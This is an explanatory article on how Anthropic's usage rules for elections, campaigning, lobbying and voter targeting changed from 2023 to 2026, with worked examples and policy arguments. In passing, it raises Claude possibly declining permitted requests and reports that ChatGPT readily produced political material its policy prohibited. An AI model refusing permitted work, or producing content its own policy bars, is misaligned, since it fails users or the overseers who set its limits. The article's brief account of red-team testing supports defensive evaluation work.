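# Anthropic's rules on using Claude for elections and political campaigns

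## What the rules have said, from 2023 to November 2026

Anthropic is an American company that makes Claude, an AI model that answers questions, drafts text and writes software. Everyone who uses Claude in Anthropic's apps or builds it into a product must follow the company's Usage Policy, which lists prohibited uses and the precautions required for riskier work. During the 2024 elections, Anthropic banned nearly all political campaigning and lobbying with Claude, even when it was honest. In September 2025 it replaced that ban with narrower rules against deception, disruption and the targeting of individual voters, and in November 2026 it removed the rule on targeting too.

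Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) include the policy, so anyone who uses the Claude app agrees to it by contract. The current text, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), applies to individuals, to developers and businesses, to customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider or reseller, and to the end users of products that contain Claude. A volunteer using the app and a consultancy selling a canvassing tool are therefore under the same prohibitions. But Anthropic reserves the right to agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

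Anthropic's contractual rules differ from the limits it builds into Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests. It also runs classifiers, automated systems that sort users' prompts and flag possible breaches, as Anthropic's *Identifiers of AI-generated material* explains. Both work on the words in a conversation, while the contract also covers what the user does afterwards. For example, Claude might write a reasonable letter about a school budget, which the user then sends to a newspaper under forty invented names. The user has broken the rules, though nothing in the conversation need have looked wrong. Conversely, Anthropic states in the 2026 text that running into a block does not by itself indicate a violation. The company does try to keep the model and the contract consistent. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test of whether Claude models declined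 300 harmful election prompts and complied with 300 legitimate ones.

The policy has had five versions, which took effect on 15 September 2023, 6 June 2024, 26 June 2024, 15 September 2025 and 12 November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*).

Three terms help in comparing the versions, though not every version uses all three. Campaigning means trying to win votes, money or public support for a candidate, party or cause. Lobbying means trying to influence the decisions of officials, legislators or regulators. Voter targeting means using data about individual voters to choose whom to address or to tailor the message. For example, a campaign targets voters when it sends a letter only to residents who skipped the last two elections, rather than to every house in town.

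### September 2023: one line, addressed to businesses

At the start of 2024, Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which was later renamed, was in force. Its one-line rule on campaigning and lobbying covered "targeted campaigns to influence the outcome of elections or referendums" and "political advocacy or lobbying", without defining any of these terms. The rule appeared in a list of "Prohibited Business Use Cases", which Anthropic introduced as things it prohibited businesses from doing. On a literal reading, a student who used Claude to write a leaflet for a friend's campaign broke no rule, and it is unclear whether a candidate's campaign committee counted as a business.

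Other rules in the document applied to everyone. They prohibited disinformation campaigns, "coordinated inauthentic behavior" (roughly, running groups of accounts that pose as independent people) and passing off Claude's writing as a human's to fool someone.

In February 2024, Anthropic described its political rule more broadly than it had written it. *Preparing for global elections in 2024* said that candidates could not use Claude to build chatbots that pretend to be them, and that Anthropic did not allow "anyone" to use Claude for targeted political campaigns.

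### June 2024: the broad ban

The wording of the next version matched that description. In May 2024 Anthropic announced clearer definitions of lobbying and campaigning in *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy (now “Usage Policy”)*, and gave the document its present name. The *Usage Policy* (2024) took effect on 6 June, with politics now among the "Universal Usage Standards", which apply to individuals as well as companies. The section on politics, "Do Not Create Political Campaigns or Interfere in Elections", had five items.

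One item prohibited promoting or advocating for "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position", and expressly included asking for votes, money or public support. Another prohibited lobbying, which Anthropic defined as actively influencing the decisions of officials, legislators or regulatory agencies on matters of law, regulation or policy. That covered both direct communication with officials and campaigns to sway the public on specific legislation. Both items applied whether or not the material was honest, so even a truthful, signed campaign leaflet broke the rules.

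The other three items covered conduct that Anthropic has prohibited ever since: campaigns that use false information to discredit people or institutions, attempts to disrupt elections (for example, by targeting voting machines or obstructing the vote count), and false information about candidates, election law or how to vote.

The words "issue or position" made the ban very wide. Someone who wanted help arguing for a bicycle lane or against a school closure was advocating a position. The lobbying item was about as broad. A tenant's email urging a city councilor to vote for a rent bill is direct communication with an official on a policy matter, so only the word "actively" left much room to argue that Claude could polish it. Claude could still explain the bill or set out the arguments on both sides. The items themselves were not limited to campaigns, although the heading refers to campaigns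 and one could object that a single email is hardly one.

The record on voter targeting is less clear. Anthropic wrote in *Elections and AI in 2024* (December 2024) that it had expanded its policies that May to address "influence campaigns, voter targeting, impersonation, and election interference". But the text that took effect on 6 June has no item on voter targeting, and it no longer includes the 2023 phrase about targeted campaigns. The word "target" appears only in rules about other things, such as tracking a person's location or aiming misleading content at particular groups.

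Anthropic nevertheless continued to treat voter targeting as a violation. Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024), from October, listed "targeted political campaigns" among the uses its policy ruled out, and an Anthropic account of its testing with outside experts gave "targeting voters" as one way bad actors might break the rules. The most likely explanation is that Anthropic was summarizing loosely. If nobody may use Claude to promote a candidate at all, a separate ban on promoting one to selected voters would have added little. An explicit item could have entered the policy in the further revision of 26 June 2024, which Rijo lists, but that would be about a month after the change Anthropic described.

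### September 2025: deception, disruption and targeting

On 15 August 2025, in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), the company announced that it was giving up the broad ban, which users had told it got in the way of legitimate work. The new text took effect on 15 September. Under the heading "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes or Engage in Targeted Campaign Activities", it prohibited:

- "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" (the targeting clause);
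- creating artificial or deceptive political movements that misrepresent their source, scale or nature;
- generating automated communications to officials or voters at scale that hide their artificial origin, or soliciting votes systematically in a way that could undermine the integrity of an election;
- making political content designed to deceive voters, including synthetic media (AI-made images, audio or video) of political figures;
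- generating or spreading false or misleading information in politics and elections, for instance about candidates, policies or voting procedures;
- lobbying or grassroots advocacy with fabricated information, or lobbying material that contains demonstrably false claims;
- inciting, glorifying or assisting the disruption of voting systems, vote counts or certification;
- content designed to suppress turnout, or to discourage legitimate participation, through deception or intimidation.

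This list is longer than the one from June 2024 but prohibits much less. It no longer includes promoting a candidate or asking for donations, and it includes lobbying only when someone uses false information. In its April 2026 tests, Anthropic counted "creating campaign content" among the legitimate requests that Claude should help with, which fits this reading.

Unlike nearly every other item, the targeting clause does not require any falsehood, concealment or disruption. An accurate email, signed by the candidate and sent to a supporter who had asked for campaign news, would still breach the clause if the campaign had used that supporter's profile to decide what to write. The clause also leaves "individual profiles or data" undefined. A voter's party registration is plainly data about an individual, while average income in a precinct is not. A first name in the greeting is also individual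 data, though hardly anyone would call using it targeting. The phrase about systematic vote solicitation is even vaguer, because every serious campaign solicits votes systematically and the text does not say how to judge when this could undermine an election.

These rules applied to the US midterms of 3 November 2026. Anthropic published their replacement on 8 October, but it took effect only on 12 November, nine days after the election. Campaigns therefore had to follow the targeting clause, which the replacement dropped, through election day. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 14 October, set out Anthropic's safeguards for the vote.

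### November 2026: the end of the targeting clause

The current text has a shorter heading, "Do Not Undermine Democratic Processes", and five items instead of eight. Users may not mass-produce automated calls or messages to voters or officials that hide that a machine made them. They may not create content or operate accounts that falsely appear to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet. The prohibitions on false political information, disrupting elections and suppressing turnout have changed little.

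The section no longer has the targeting clause, and no other item in it replaces that clause. The phrase about systematic vote solicitation and the separate item on dishonest lobbying are also gone. The lobbying removal matters less than it might seem, because the policy's general section on disinformation still prohibits misleading information about laws, regulations and events. The rule on synthetic media of politicians is now mostly about labeling, since the new item refers to media "not disclosed as synthetic".

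The rule against artificial political movements has moved. In Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), the company explained that its restrictions on fake accounts and fabricated news sites lay scattered across several sections, and that it had gathered them into a new one, "Do Not Engage in Deceptive Campaigns or Artificial Activity". The section applies to commercial deception as well as political. It covers the usual methods of influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to sway opinion through fake personas, fabricated content or hidden sponsorship. Users may not:

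- run fake personas, accounts, media outlets or organizations that mislead people about who is behind a message or how many people agree with it;
- misrepresent or hide the sponsor of messages meant to influence public opinion or officials;
- spread content through seemingly independent sites or accounts to hide its common source;
- plant content of disguised origin where search engines and AI systems will draw on it;
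- build or maintain tools for such campaigns;
- sell any of this as a service, or raise money for it.

The item on sponsorship is important for lobbyists. A trade association would breach it by having Claude write a policy brief and then releasing the brief through a front group, even if everything in the brief were accurate.

General rules on privacy and surveillance now limit a campaign's use of voter data. Users may not violate privacy law, or collect private information such as health data or non-public contact details without permission. They may not use biometric data, such as facial images, to infer people's political opinions. They may not track people without their consent by monitoring their online activities, communications or associations, and this includes analyzing previously collected data. They also may not score individuals on their trustworthiness or "social behavior" without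 notice or consent. Campaigns often score voters on how likely they are to turn out, and it is unclear whether voting counts as social behavior under this rule.

Another privacy rule prohibits combining personal data from multiple sources into profiles of individuals, for sale or disclosure to third parties, without those individuals' awareness and agreement. The rule ends with the words "in furtherance of use prohibited under this Usage Policy". Voter-data vendors do roughly this kind of profiling, but honest voter targeting is no longer a prohibited use, so a vendor who builds profiles for honest campaigns seems to fall outside the rule.

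Anthropic also stated, for the first time, that its prohibitions do not categorically exclude any industry or line of business. A lobbying firm can now use Claude for its main work, which the June 2024 text did not allow.

Finally, Anthropic lowered the threshold for enforcement. In 2023 it could act if it discovered a violation, and in the 2024 and 2025 texts if it learned of one. It may now act if it suspects that a user "may have violated" the policy. Penalties range from a warning to the loss of the account. Warnings and limits are additions to the 2025 list, as Rijo points out, but the 2023 text also included warnings. In principle, a campaign could lose access in the last week before a vote, before Anthropic had established that the campaign violated the policy.

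### Five requests under three texts

The table applies the June 2024, September 2025 and November 2026 wording to five requests someone might make to Claude. "Breach" means the user would break the policy, whether or not Claude would refuse.

| Request | June 2024 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An op-ed for a carbon tax | Breach: advocates a position | No breach if truthful | No breach if truthful and open about any sponsor |
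| A stump speech for a council candidate | Breach: promotes a candidate | No breach if truthful | No breach if truthful |
| Fundraising emails tailored from voter records | Breach: solicits money for a political cause | Breach: targeting clause | Arguable: depends on the data and on disclosure |
| A nonprofit's translated voting guide, sent to listed households | No breach if neutral and accurate | Arguable: may be "vote targeting" | No breach if accurate and the list is lawful |
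| A call faking an election official | Breach | Breach | Breach |

The fake call was clearly a breach even in June 2024, when Claude produced only text and could have written only the script, because the policy already prohibited impersonating real entities to mislead people. The 2026 item on content that falsely appears to come from an election authority covers it directly, and a single call is enough to break that rule.

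The 2026 text's rules on fraud may also apply to the op-ed. They prohibit submitting "AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution", while the matching item in June 2024 concerned plagiarism and academic dishonesty. An honest writer who sends a Claude-drafted op-ed to a newspaper that does not accept AI-assisted work may therefore break the policy, whatever the op-ed says about the carbon tax.

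The fundraising emails are the hardest to judge under the current rules. A campaign that uses a lawfully obtained voter roll is in a much better position than one that has acquired private phone numbers without permission. There is also a rule on automated messages that conceal their artificial origin. If Claude writes 50,000 different emails, each signed by the candidate, it is unclear whether failing to mention AI counts as concealment, and whether the messages are still "automated" if a staff member approves each batch. Anthropic does require AI agents that communicate directly with outside users to disclose that they are AI. A system that also answered donors' replies would probably need such a notice, while a one-way mailing might not.

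The 2025 text was more permissive than the broad ban on almost everything else, but it may have been stricter on the voting guide. A neutral guide promotes no candidate, party or position, so in June 2024 the main questions were whether it was accurate and whether the nonprofit had the addresses legitimately. If the nonprofit picked households from records of the language each voter speaks, however, it was using individual data to reach people about voting, which the 2025 clause on "vote targeting" may have covered. The more natural reading is probably that the clause covers only attempts to win votes for somebody, but it doesn't say so. Accuracy matters under all three texts. A mistranslated registration deadline is false information about voting procedures, and none of the texts requires that the user meant to mislead anyone.

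## The case for keeping Claude out of campaigns

Anthropic justified its ban mainly by saying that generative AI was relatively new. In February 2024, with more than half of the world's population due to vote that year, the company wrote that it was taking "a cautious approach" to politics for this reason. It added that it expected people to find uses for AI that the developers had not foreseen.

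In the post, Anthropic ruled out targeted campaigns and also chatbots that pretend to be a candidate, even when the candidate builds them, so the objection cannot have been that someone was using the candidate's identity without permission. Anthropic did not explain its objection, but presumably a voter might think the candidate was really answering, or the chatbot might invent a position the candidate does not hold.

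The ban was one part of Anthropic's election work, which had begun in July 2023. The company also tested how Claude responded to attempts at misuse, and it referred people to reliable sources when they asked where or how to vote. When a classifier detected such a question from an American user, a pop-up would offer a link to TurboVote, a voting information service from the nonpartisan organization Democracy Works. Anthropic said it did this because its models still "hallucinated", or sometimes stated invented facts, and because it did not retrain them often enough to keep up with particular elections. When France called snap elections that summer, for example, Claude could not give accurate information about the new dates because its training data ended in April.

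These reasons support the pop-up better than they support the ban. A voter who gets a wrong date from Claude may miss the election, but a campaign can check a leaflet before printing it.

On the day of the post, Anthropic and 19 other companies signed an accord against deepfakes (realistic fake media) of candidates and election officials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to roll out new features for combating election misinformation* (2024). Anthropic's ban on campaigning went much further than the accord, which was about deception.

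### Enforcement and testing in 2024

Anthropic enforced its rules partly with Claude. Anthropic's *Testing and mitigating elections-related risks* (2024) describes a specially trained version of Claude that checked users' prompts and the model's answers against the Usage Policy in real time. Its assessments could trigger an automatic response or a review by staff. Users who broke the rules normally got a warning first. Anthropic suspended accounts only in extreme cases, after a person had checked for false positives. It also audited how developers were using Claude and worked with Amazon and Google to find election-related abuse by customers who used Claude through those companies' cloud services.

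To find weaknesses, Anthropic brought in outside experts such as Isabelle Frances-Wright of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches extremism and disinformation. Together they first chose a topic, such as voting procedures or the targeting of voters. The experts then tried each prompt several times, starting with questions an ordinary person might ask, such as which forms of ID Ohio accepts at the polls, and moving on to deliberate attempts at misuse. Afterward, the experts and Anthropic reviewed the results and decided what to fix.

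An early round of testing showed that Claude sometimes gave incorrect or outdated answers about voter registration, and the reviewers identified about ten remedies. Anthropic then had a language model write hundreds of similar questions to test on a larger scale. Staff checked 64 of more than 700 questions about European elections and judged 89% of those 64 generally relevant. On this test, telling Claude clearly when its training data ended produced a 47.2% improvement in how it handled that limitation. Further training produced a 10.4% improvement in how often it referred people to authoritative sources.

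Both figures are about giving voters good information, so they don't measure how well Anthropic kept campaigns away from Claude. But Anthropic said the test results had led it to add wording against advocating for particular positions, parties or candidates, the part of the June 2024 text that made the ban so wide.

### What Anthropic found by December 2024

At the end of the year, Anthropic reported about 100 election-related enforcement actions worldwide, including warnings and, for some repeat violators, account bans. Election-related activity made up less than 0.5% of product use, rising to just over 1% in the weeks before the US vote.

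Anthropic also used Clio, a tool that sorts conversations into topics, to see what people were asking. In the week of the US election, about two-thirds of election-related conversations asked Claude to explain or analyze politics, policies, current events or voting data. A small proportion of election-related conversations broke the Usage Policy, and most of these violations involved political campaigning.

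A supporter of the ban can take this last finding as evidence that it worked, because campaigners did try to use Claude and Anthropic stopped some of them. A critic can answer that a ban on campaigning will of course catch campaigning, and that much of what it caught may have been ordinary speeches and leaflets. Anthropic did not report how many of the violations involved deception. But it had separate rules against misinformation and election interference, and if lies had been the main problem, one would expect those rules to appear in the review instead. The critic's reading therefore seems to deserve more weight, although open campaigning is also much easier to detect than well-hidden deception, so the mix of violations partly reflects what Anthropic was able to see.

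The low number of enforcement actions is ambiguous too. Perhaps few campaigns tried to use Claude, or the ban deterred them, or Anthropic missed many violations. The figure also leaves out people who gave up on harmless projects after reading the rules, and the loss of those projects is the main drawback of a broad ban.

### The argument for a broad ban

Anthropic never set out a full argument for the ban, but one can build a fairly strong one from its statements and those of others who wanted similar rules. It has four premises:

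1. Nobody knew how AI would affect elections, and mistakes in an election are hard to undo.
2. A rule against all campaigning is easier to apply than a rule against deceptive campaigning.
3. A company that helps no campaign cannot be accused of helping one side.
4. AI allows persuasion on such a scale that even honest persuasion becomes a different thing.

Anthropic justified its broad ban mostly by uncertainty. When it announced the end of the ban in August 2025, it still defended the policy as appropriate "given the unknown risks" of AI-generated content. OpenAI (2024), the company behind ChatGPT, had given a more specific reason. It did not yet know how effective its tools might be for personalized persuasion, and until it did, it would not let people use them to build applications for campaigning or lobbying.

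This was a reasonable position in early 2024. Campaigns could still write their own leaflets without Claude, while a serious mistake by an AI company might have affected who governed a country. But the argument rested on how little people knew, so it should weaken as they learn more. In *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, Harper (2024) asked developers to prohibit campaign activities "at least in the short term" and to publish goals for what would come later. Anthropic did not say in its February post what evidence would end the ban. A ban also gives a company fewer chances to see how real campaigns use its model, though the company can still run experiments on persuasion.

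OpenAI now gives a different reason for its limits. According to its *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, they are meant to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That reason could justify a ban for much longer, since it is hard to say when a society has adapted.

The case for a simple rule is stronger, because the text of a message usually shows whether it asks for votes. Whether the message deceives anyone may depend on who sends it, who paid for it and whether its claims are true, and a classifier often has none of that information.

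In January 2024, a political committee supporting Dean Phillips, who was challenging Joe Biden for the Democratic presidential nomination, released Dean.Bot, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology to imitate Phillips. GZERO Media's *AI has entered the race to primary Joe Biden* reported that the bot disclosed it was AI. OpenAI removed the developer's account within days. The Hill's *OpenAI bans developer of Dean Phillips bot, its first known political restriction* reported that the company cited its bans on campaigning and on impersonating people without consent. Under a rule against deception, OpenAI would have had to decide whether a bot that disclosed it was AI could still mislead voters.

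However, simple rules tend to acquire exceptions. In 2023, OpenAI objected when FiscalNote, a company in Washington, advertised that it would use ChatGPT to make lobbying and advocacy more productive. Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics* reported that FiscalNote then changed its press release to say it would use ChatGPT only for "grassroots advocacy campaigns". It is not obvious whether a lobbying firm that organizes thousands of citizens to write to Congress is doing grassroots advocacy or lobbying. Anthropic's 2024 text had no such exception, which made the rule clearer but meant it also covered a resident arguing for a bicycle lane.

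A clear rule can also go unenforced. In 2023, a Washington Post investigation found that ChatGPT would still readily produce political material that OpenAI prohibited, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies*. The Mozilla Foundation later generated personalized campaign ads in perhaps five minutes with an ordinary subscription. Both tests used ChatGPT, not Claude, but any company with a broad ban could have the same problem. Careful users who obey the ban lose a useful tool while others keep using it for campaigns.

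Neutrality matters to AI companies because they are under political pressure. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) notes that critics on the right accuse them of building models biased against conservatives. It also notes that Donald Trump threatened Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, with jail over a politically neutral donation he had made to help run the 2020 election. A company that refuses every campaign can at least give every critic the same answer.

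But the same refusal does not affect every campaign equally. According to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), Republican campaigns were using AI much more than Democratic ones by April 2026, so an effective industry-wide ban would have hurt Republicans more. Allowing campaigns to use AI gives more help to whichever side uses it more. A ban may also benefit incumbents. Harper, who supports a ban, acknowledged that AI could help challengers reach voters cheaply and compete with well-funded opponents.

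Refusals can also look biased. Bernard noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic now mark a model down for declining to discuss certain political topics. Anthropic's political conduct also extends beyond its product rules. It has since announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, a political group that supports AI regulation. A broad ban protects Anthropic from the charge that Claude wrote one party's advertisements, but probably not from much else.

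The best reason to worry about honest campaigning is scale. Harper warned that a campaign could give an AI model its voter file and get extremely targeted strategies for persuasion and turnout, along with more content than most campaigns could produce themselves. Accountable Tech's *Democracy By Design* (2023) raised the possibility of ads that exploit a voter's behavior, identity or even inferred mood.

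Suppose a candidate sends 50,000 individually written letters, promising lower taxes to one household and better services to the next. Every letter might accurately describe part of the platform, but opponents and journalists could not easily see what the candidate was telling people, so they could not challenge it as they would a leaflet or a television ad.

Volume can also cause problems for institutions. Harper's example is Eagle AI, software that analyzes voter registration records and helps users challenge registrations in bulk. Election offices may then have to review hundreds of thousands of valid registrations.

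Still, this premise supports restrictions only on mass-produced and targeted messages. A volunteer who uses Claude to improve one speech creates no problem of scale. I think the strongest defense of the broad ban is that Claude sees individual requests, not the whole campaign, and a user can spread thousands of requests across many accounts. If Anthropic allows each letter, it needs another way to notice that there are 50,000 of them. But this defense justifies banning campaign messages much better than it justifies banning a tenant's email to a councilor.

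### Who still wants such a ban

OpenAI comes closest to Anthropic's old position. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. But OpenAI defines campaigning much more narrowly than the term suggests, as producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A campaign can use ChatGPT to suggest slogans, analyze polls or draft a speech for a person to deliver, but not to create mass emails, choose which voters should get which message or run a public chatbot. OpenAI prohibits messages tailored to individuals or groups even if a person reviews them before they go out.

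Bernard noted that OpenAI's public statements were more permissive than its formal ban. In October 2026, shortly before the midterms, OpenAI reaffirmed the restriction on scaled messaging. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) justifies the restriction on the grounds that the public, policymakers, campaigns and companies need time to develop norms for AI in politics. The company also refused political ads on its platform for that election cycle. According to Bernard, Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, prohibits campaign use too.

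Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), by contrast, has no general ban on campaigning or lobbying. It prohibits misleading claims about democratic processes, and impersonation without disclosure, when the purpose is to deceive. In *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*, Richardson (2026), Google's vice president for trust and safety, wrote that the company offers campaigns training in how to use AI responsibly. Richardson described its priorities as reliable information for voters, protection from abuse and security for people at high risk. In 2024, "out of an abundance of caution", Google had limited which of voters' election questions its Gemini chatbot would answer, according to The Nightly's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*. Bernard found that Gemini was answering such questions by June 2026.

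Outside the companies, support is strongest for limits on targeting. Accountable Tech wanted online platforms to ban AI-generated political ads that use personal data to tailor content to individual voters. Harper's proposal was broader. It covered campaign messages, fundraising, advertisements and voter data analysis, but did not ban lobbying.

In June 2026, 24 organizations, including Common Cause, the NAACP and Verified Voting, wrote to technology companies about the coming midterms. The letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), urged all AI developers to restrict electoral content, particularly targeted campaign activities and political ads, or at least to require labels on AI-generated material. Less than four months later, Anthropic published the policy that removed its targeting clause. That policy's disclosure rules for synthetic media and automated messages do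 meet part of the groups' request for labels.

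## The case for loosening the ban, and how the changes were received

Anthropic loosened its rules in 2025 and again in 2026, and defended each change by citing harmless work that the old wording had obstructed. Most of the examples are convincing. But both changes gave campaigns and lobbyists more freedom than that work required, so the case for loosening needs other arguments too.

### The complaints behind the 2025 narrowing

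Anthropic explained in two short paragraphs why it ended the broad ban. Users had told the company that the ban limited policy research, civic education and political writing. Anthropic said the narrower rules would still prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". "Invasive" presumably refers to the targeting clause, since the other rules are mostly about falsehood, concealment and disruption.

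The ban clearly limited political writing, because the June 2024 text prohibited advocating any position, which is what an op-ed does. Its effect on research and education is less obvious. A researcher could always ask Claude to summarize the evidence on rent control, but a think tank's report usually ends with a recommendation, and helping with that was advocacy. A teacher could ask how a bill becomes law, but it was unclear whether the rules allowed a request for a persuasive speech about a real ballot measure for students to critique.

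Anthropic did not say how many projects the ban had blocked or describe any of them, so it is hard to know how much of the trouble came from the rules and how much from Claude declining requests that the rules allowed. The difference matters because Anthropic could have reduced those refusals without changing its policy.

In August 2025, Anthropic called the risks AI poses to elections "still prominent". It had justified its caution in 2024 by how little anyone knew, and it did not say it had since learned anything reassuring. It argued, in effect, that the ban was too restrictive. That argument can be sound even if the risks are unchanged, provided the ban mostly stopped harmless work and narrower rules could deal with the rest. Anthropic's finding that most violations in 2024 involved political campaigning fits this argument if much of that campaigning was honest.

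Anthropic also said that its "enforcement priorities" had helped shape the wider update. A narrower ban might improve enforcement against deception, because reviewers who spend less time on leaflets have more time for networks of fake accounts. Anthropic did not state this benefit explicitly.

Anthropic also did not explain how it would detect targeting. A campaign could sort its voter file in a spreadsheet and then ask Claude for a friendly letter to retired homeowners who worry about property taxes. The request would contain no names or records and would look much like one from a candidate preparing for a meeting at a retirement home. Anthropic would have a good chance of noticing the targeting only if the campaign uploaded the voter file or described what it was doing, so the clause was likely to catch only open or careless campaigns.

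Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the change, since campaigns, consultants and lobbying firms are potential customers. That makes the lack of figures more frustrating, though it is no reason to doubt that users complained.

### Dropping the targeting clause

In October 2026, Anthropic described its next round of changes to the election rules as "refocusing" them. It said the targeting clause had also blocked nonprofits from preparing voter information in several languages and election officials from telling voters that a ballot needed correcting.

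In many American states, a voter who forgets to sign the envelope of a mail ballot can fix the mistake, but only if an official contacts them before the deadline. The official has to use that voter's record to write the notice. The clause was not limited to targeting that favored a candidate or party, so it was unclear whether it covered such notices. Nonprofits with translated voting guides faced the same ambiguity.

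A short exception would probably have solved both problems. Anthropic could have written that the clause did not prohibit accurate, nonpartisan information about how to vote or correct a ballot. The current policy has similar exceptions elsewhere. Its impersonation rule does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, and its surveillance section allows for journalism and aggregated analysis.

An exception would have had its own difficulties. A nonprofit might send a neutral guide only to neighborhoods that lean heavily toward one party. Parties also contact their own supporters about faulty ballots, and their messages can be as accurate as the county's. If the exception had depended on who was sending the message, Claude would often have had no way to check. An exception based on content would have let parties help their own side's votes count, but that seems tolerable, since the information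 is true and the voters are entitled to it. Such an exception therefore looks workable, and the two examples do not show that Anthropic needed to remove the whole clause.

Full removal adds a good deal for partisan campaigns. Subject to the rules on privacy and deception, a campaign can now have Claude:

- adjust fundraising emails to each donor's past gifts;
- write a different script for each door a volunteer knocks on;
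- pick out the lapsed voters who are most worth chasing;
- draft separate arguments for voters with different concerns.

Anthropic noted in the same announcement that Claude had taken on "longer, more independent work" over the past year. A single staff member may therefore be able to give Claude a voter file and get back a plan and the letters to carry it out. This makes the freedom more useful to campaigns and Harper's 2024 warning about AI-driven targeting more pressing.

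There is a reasonable defense of going this far. American campaigns have used voter rolls for decades to decide whom to call and visit, and a truthful letter about school funding does not become wrong because the sender chose parents to receive it. If the worry is that targeting is invasive, a privacy rule can restrict how anyone obtains and uses personal data for any purpose, political or not, which is roughly what the current policy does. But this defense depends on the view that targeted persuasion is acceptable whenever the message is true and the data lawful. An official's notice about an unsigned envelope does not support that view, and OpenAI evidently does not share it, since it still prohibits tailored campaign messages.

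Anthropic also had options between a narrow exception and full removal. For example, it could have let campaigns use individual data to encourage turnout but not to tailor arguments, or banned only tailoring based on sensitive traits such as religion. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that misuse "remained rare", but the targeting clause still applied on election day, so the midterms offer little help in judging which option would have been best.

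### The wider case for letting campaigns use Claude

The most general argument for permission is that persuasion is a normal part of democracy. Candidates ask for votes, unions and businesses lobby legislators, and residents try to persuade their local council. When a campaign lies or hides who is paying for a message, the harm comes from the lie or the concealment, whether a person or an AI model wrote the words. On this view, a rule against all campaigning prohibits much legitimate speech to stop a small amount of fraud.

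Anthropic has moved toward this view, but its public statements support only part of it. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI models could be "a positive force for the democratic process" if they answered voters' questions accurately and impartially. A stump speech is partial by design, so defending it requires claiming that voters benefit from hearing each side make its own case well. That seems right for speeches and leaflets, which opponents can read and answer, but less clearly right for thousands of private messages that opponents never see.

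A project on free expression, which Bernard mentions, is another sign of Anthropic's interest in speech. Anthropic conducted it with three outside organizations, including the Foundation for American Innovation. The project suggests that Anthropic had come to see drawbacks in refusing to discuss politics, though it does not show that concern for free speech caused either change to the rules.

Small campaigns probably have the most to gain from help with drafting. A candidate for a school board may have a full-time job and no staff, and still needs a website, a flyer, a speech and answers to the local newspaper's questionnaire. A Senate campaign already employs people to write all of these. Claude saves both of them time, but without it the school board candidate may not get the flyer written at all.

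This argument supports the 2025 narrowing better than the removal of the targeting clause. Targeting depends on data, and large campaigns usually have more of it, along with staff who can test which messages work. But a small campaign that could never afford a data consultant may now be able to get some of the same analysis from Claude, using a lawfully obtained voter roll. It's hard to say in advance which effect will be larger, so a tool that helps small campaigns write won't necessarily help them catch up in targeting.

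A third argument is that the June 2024 ban on advocating any "issue or position" burdens individuals more than organizations with staff. A trade association can manage without Claude because it employs people to write to legislators, while a tenant with one free evening benefits much more from help with an email.

The wording also weakens the claim that a broad ban is easy to apply. A request for votes is easy to recognize, but what counts as an "issue" is much less clear. A hospital that encourages vaccination takes a position on something many people regard as political, and so does a parent who wants school to start later. Anthropic would have had to decide which of these were political advocacy, the kind of judgment a simple rule is supposed to avoid. However, this is an objection to the breadth of the 2024 text, and a ban limited to candidates, parties and ballot measures would have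 avoided most of the problem.

Finally, a campaign that cannot use Claude can use another AI model. Google has no general ban on campaigning, and Bernard found that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no clear policies on elections. Anthropic's ban therefore did little to reduce the total amount of AI-written campaign material. But the same reasoning would excuse helping people run fake accounts, and a company can have good reason to refuse to take part in something even if others will do it. The alternatives matter mainly when the work is honest, because refusing then prevents little harm and still inconveniences the user.

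### How the press and outside experts responded

The 2025 narrowing of the ban attracted little attention. Neowin's *Anthropic updates policy to tackle new agentic AI risks* covered the rules for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence, before reporting that Anthropic had "eased up" on politics. It mentioned the remaining restrictions on deceptive and disruptive uses but left out the targeting clause, so a campaign manager who relied on the article could easily have broken the rules. Tech Edition's *Anthropic updates AI rules to address rising safety concerns* also put weapons and cybersecurity ahead of the political changes. This order was understandable, since Anthropic's own announcement had started with cybersecurity and readers are likely to find biological weapons more alarming than campaign leaflets.

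In an online forum dispute mainly about governments, one participant accused Anthropic of supporting disinformation campaigns. Another responded by quoting the 2025 rules against misinformation and political deception. The accuser replied that Anthropic could agree to different terms with the US military in contracts that outsiders cannot read. The other participant then cited Anthropic's published account of these exceptions, under which disinformation campaigns remain prohibited. The accuser objected that Anthropic had offered this only as an example, so it might not apply to every contract.

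Anthropic's policy lets it tailor restrictions for certain government customers, so it is fair to ask about unpublished terms. But the accuser produced no contract that permitted disinformation, and the exchange is irrelevant to whether an ordinary campaign should be able to use Claude for a truthful speech.

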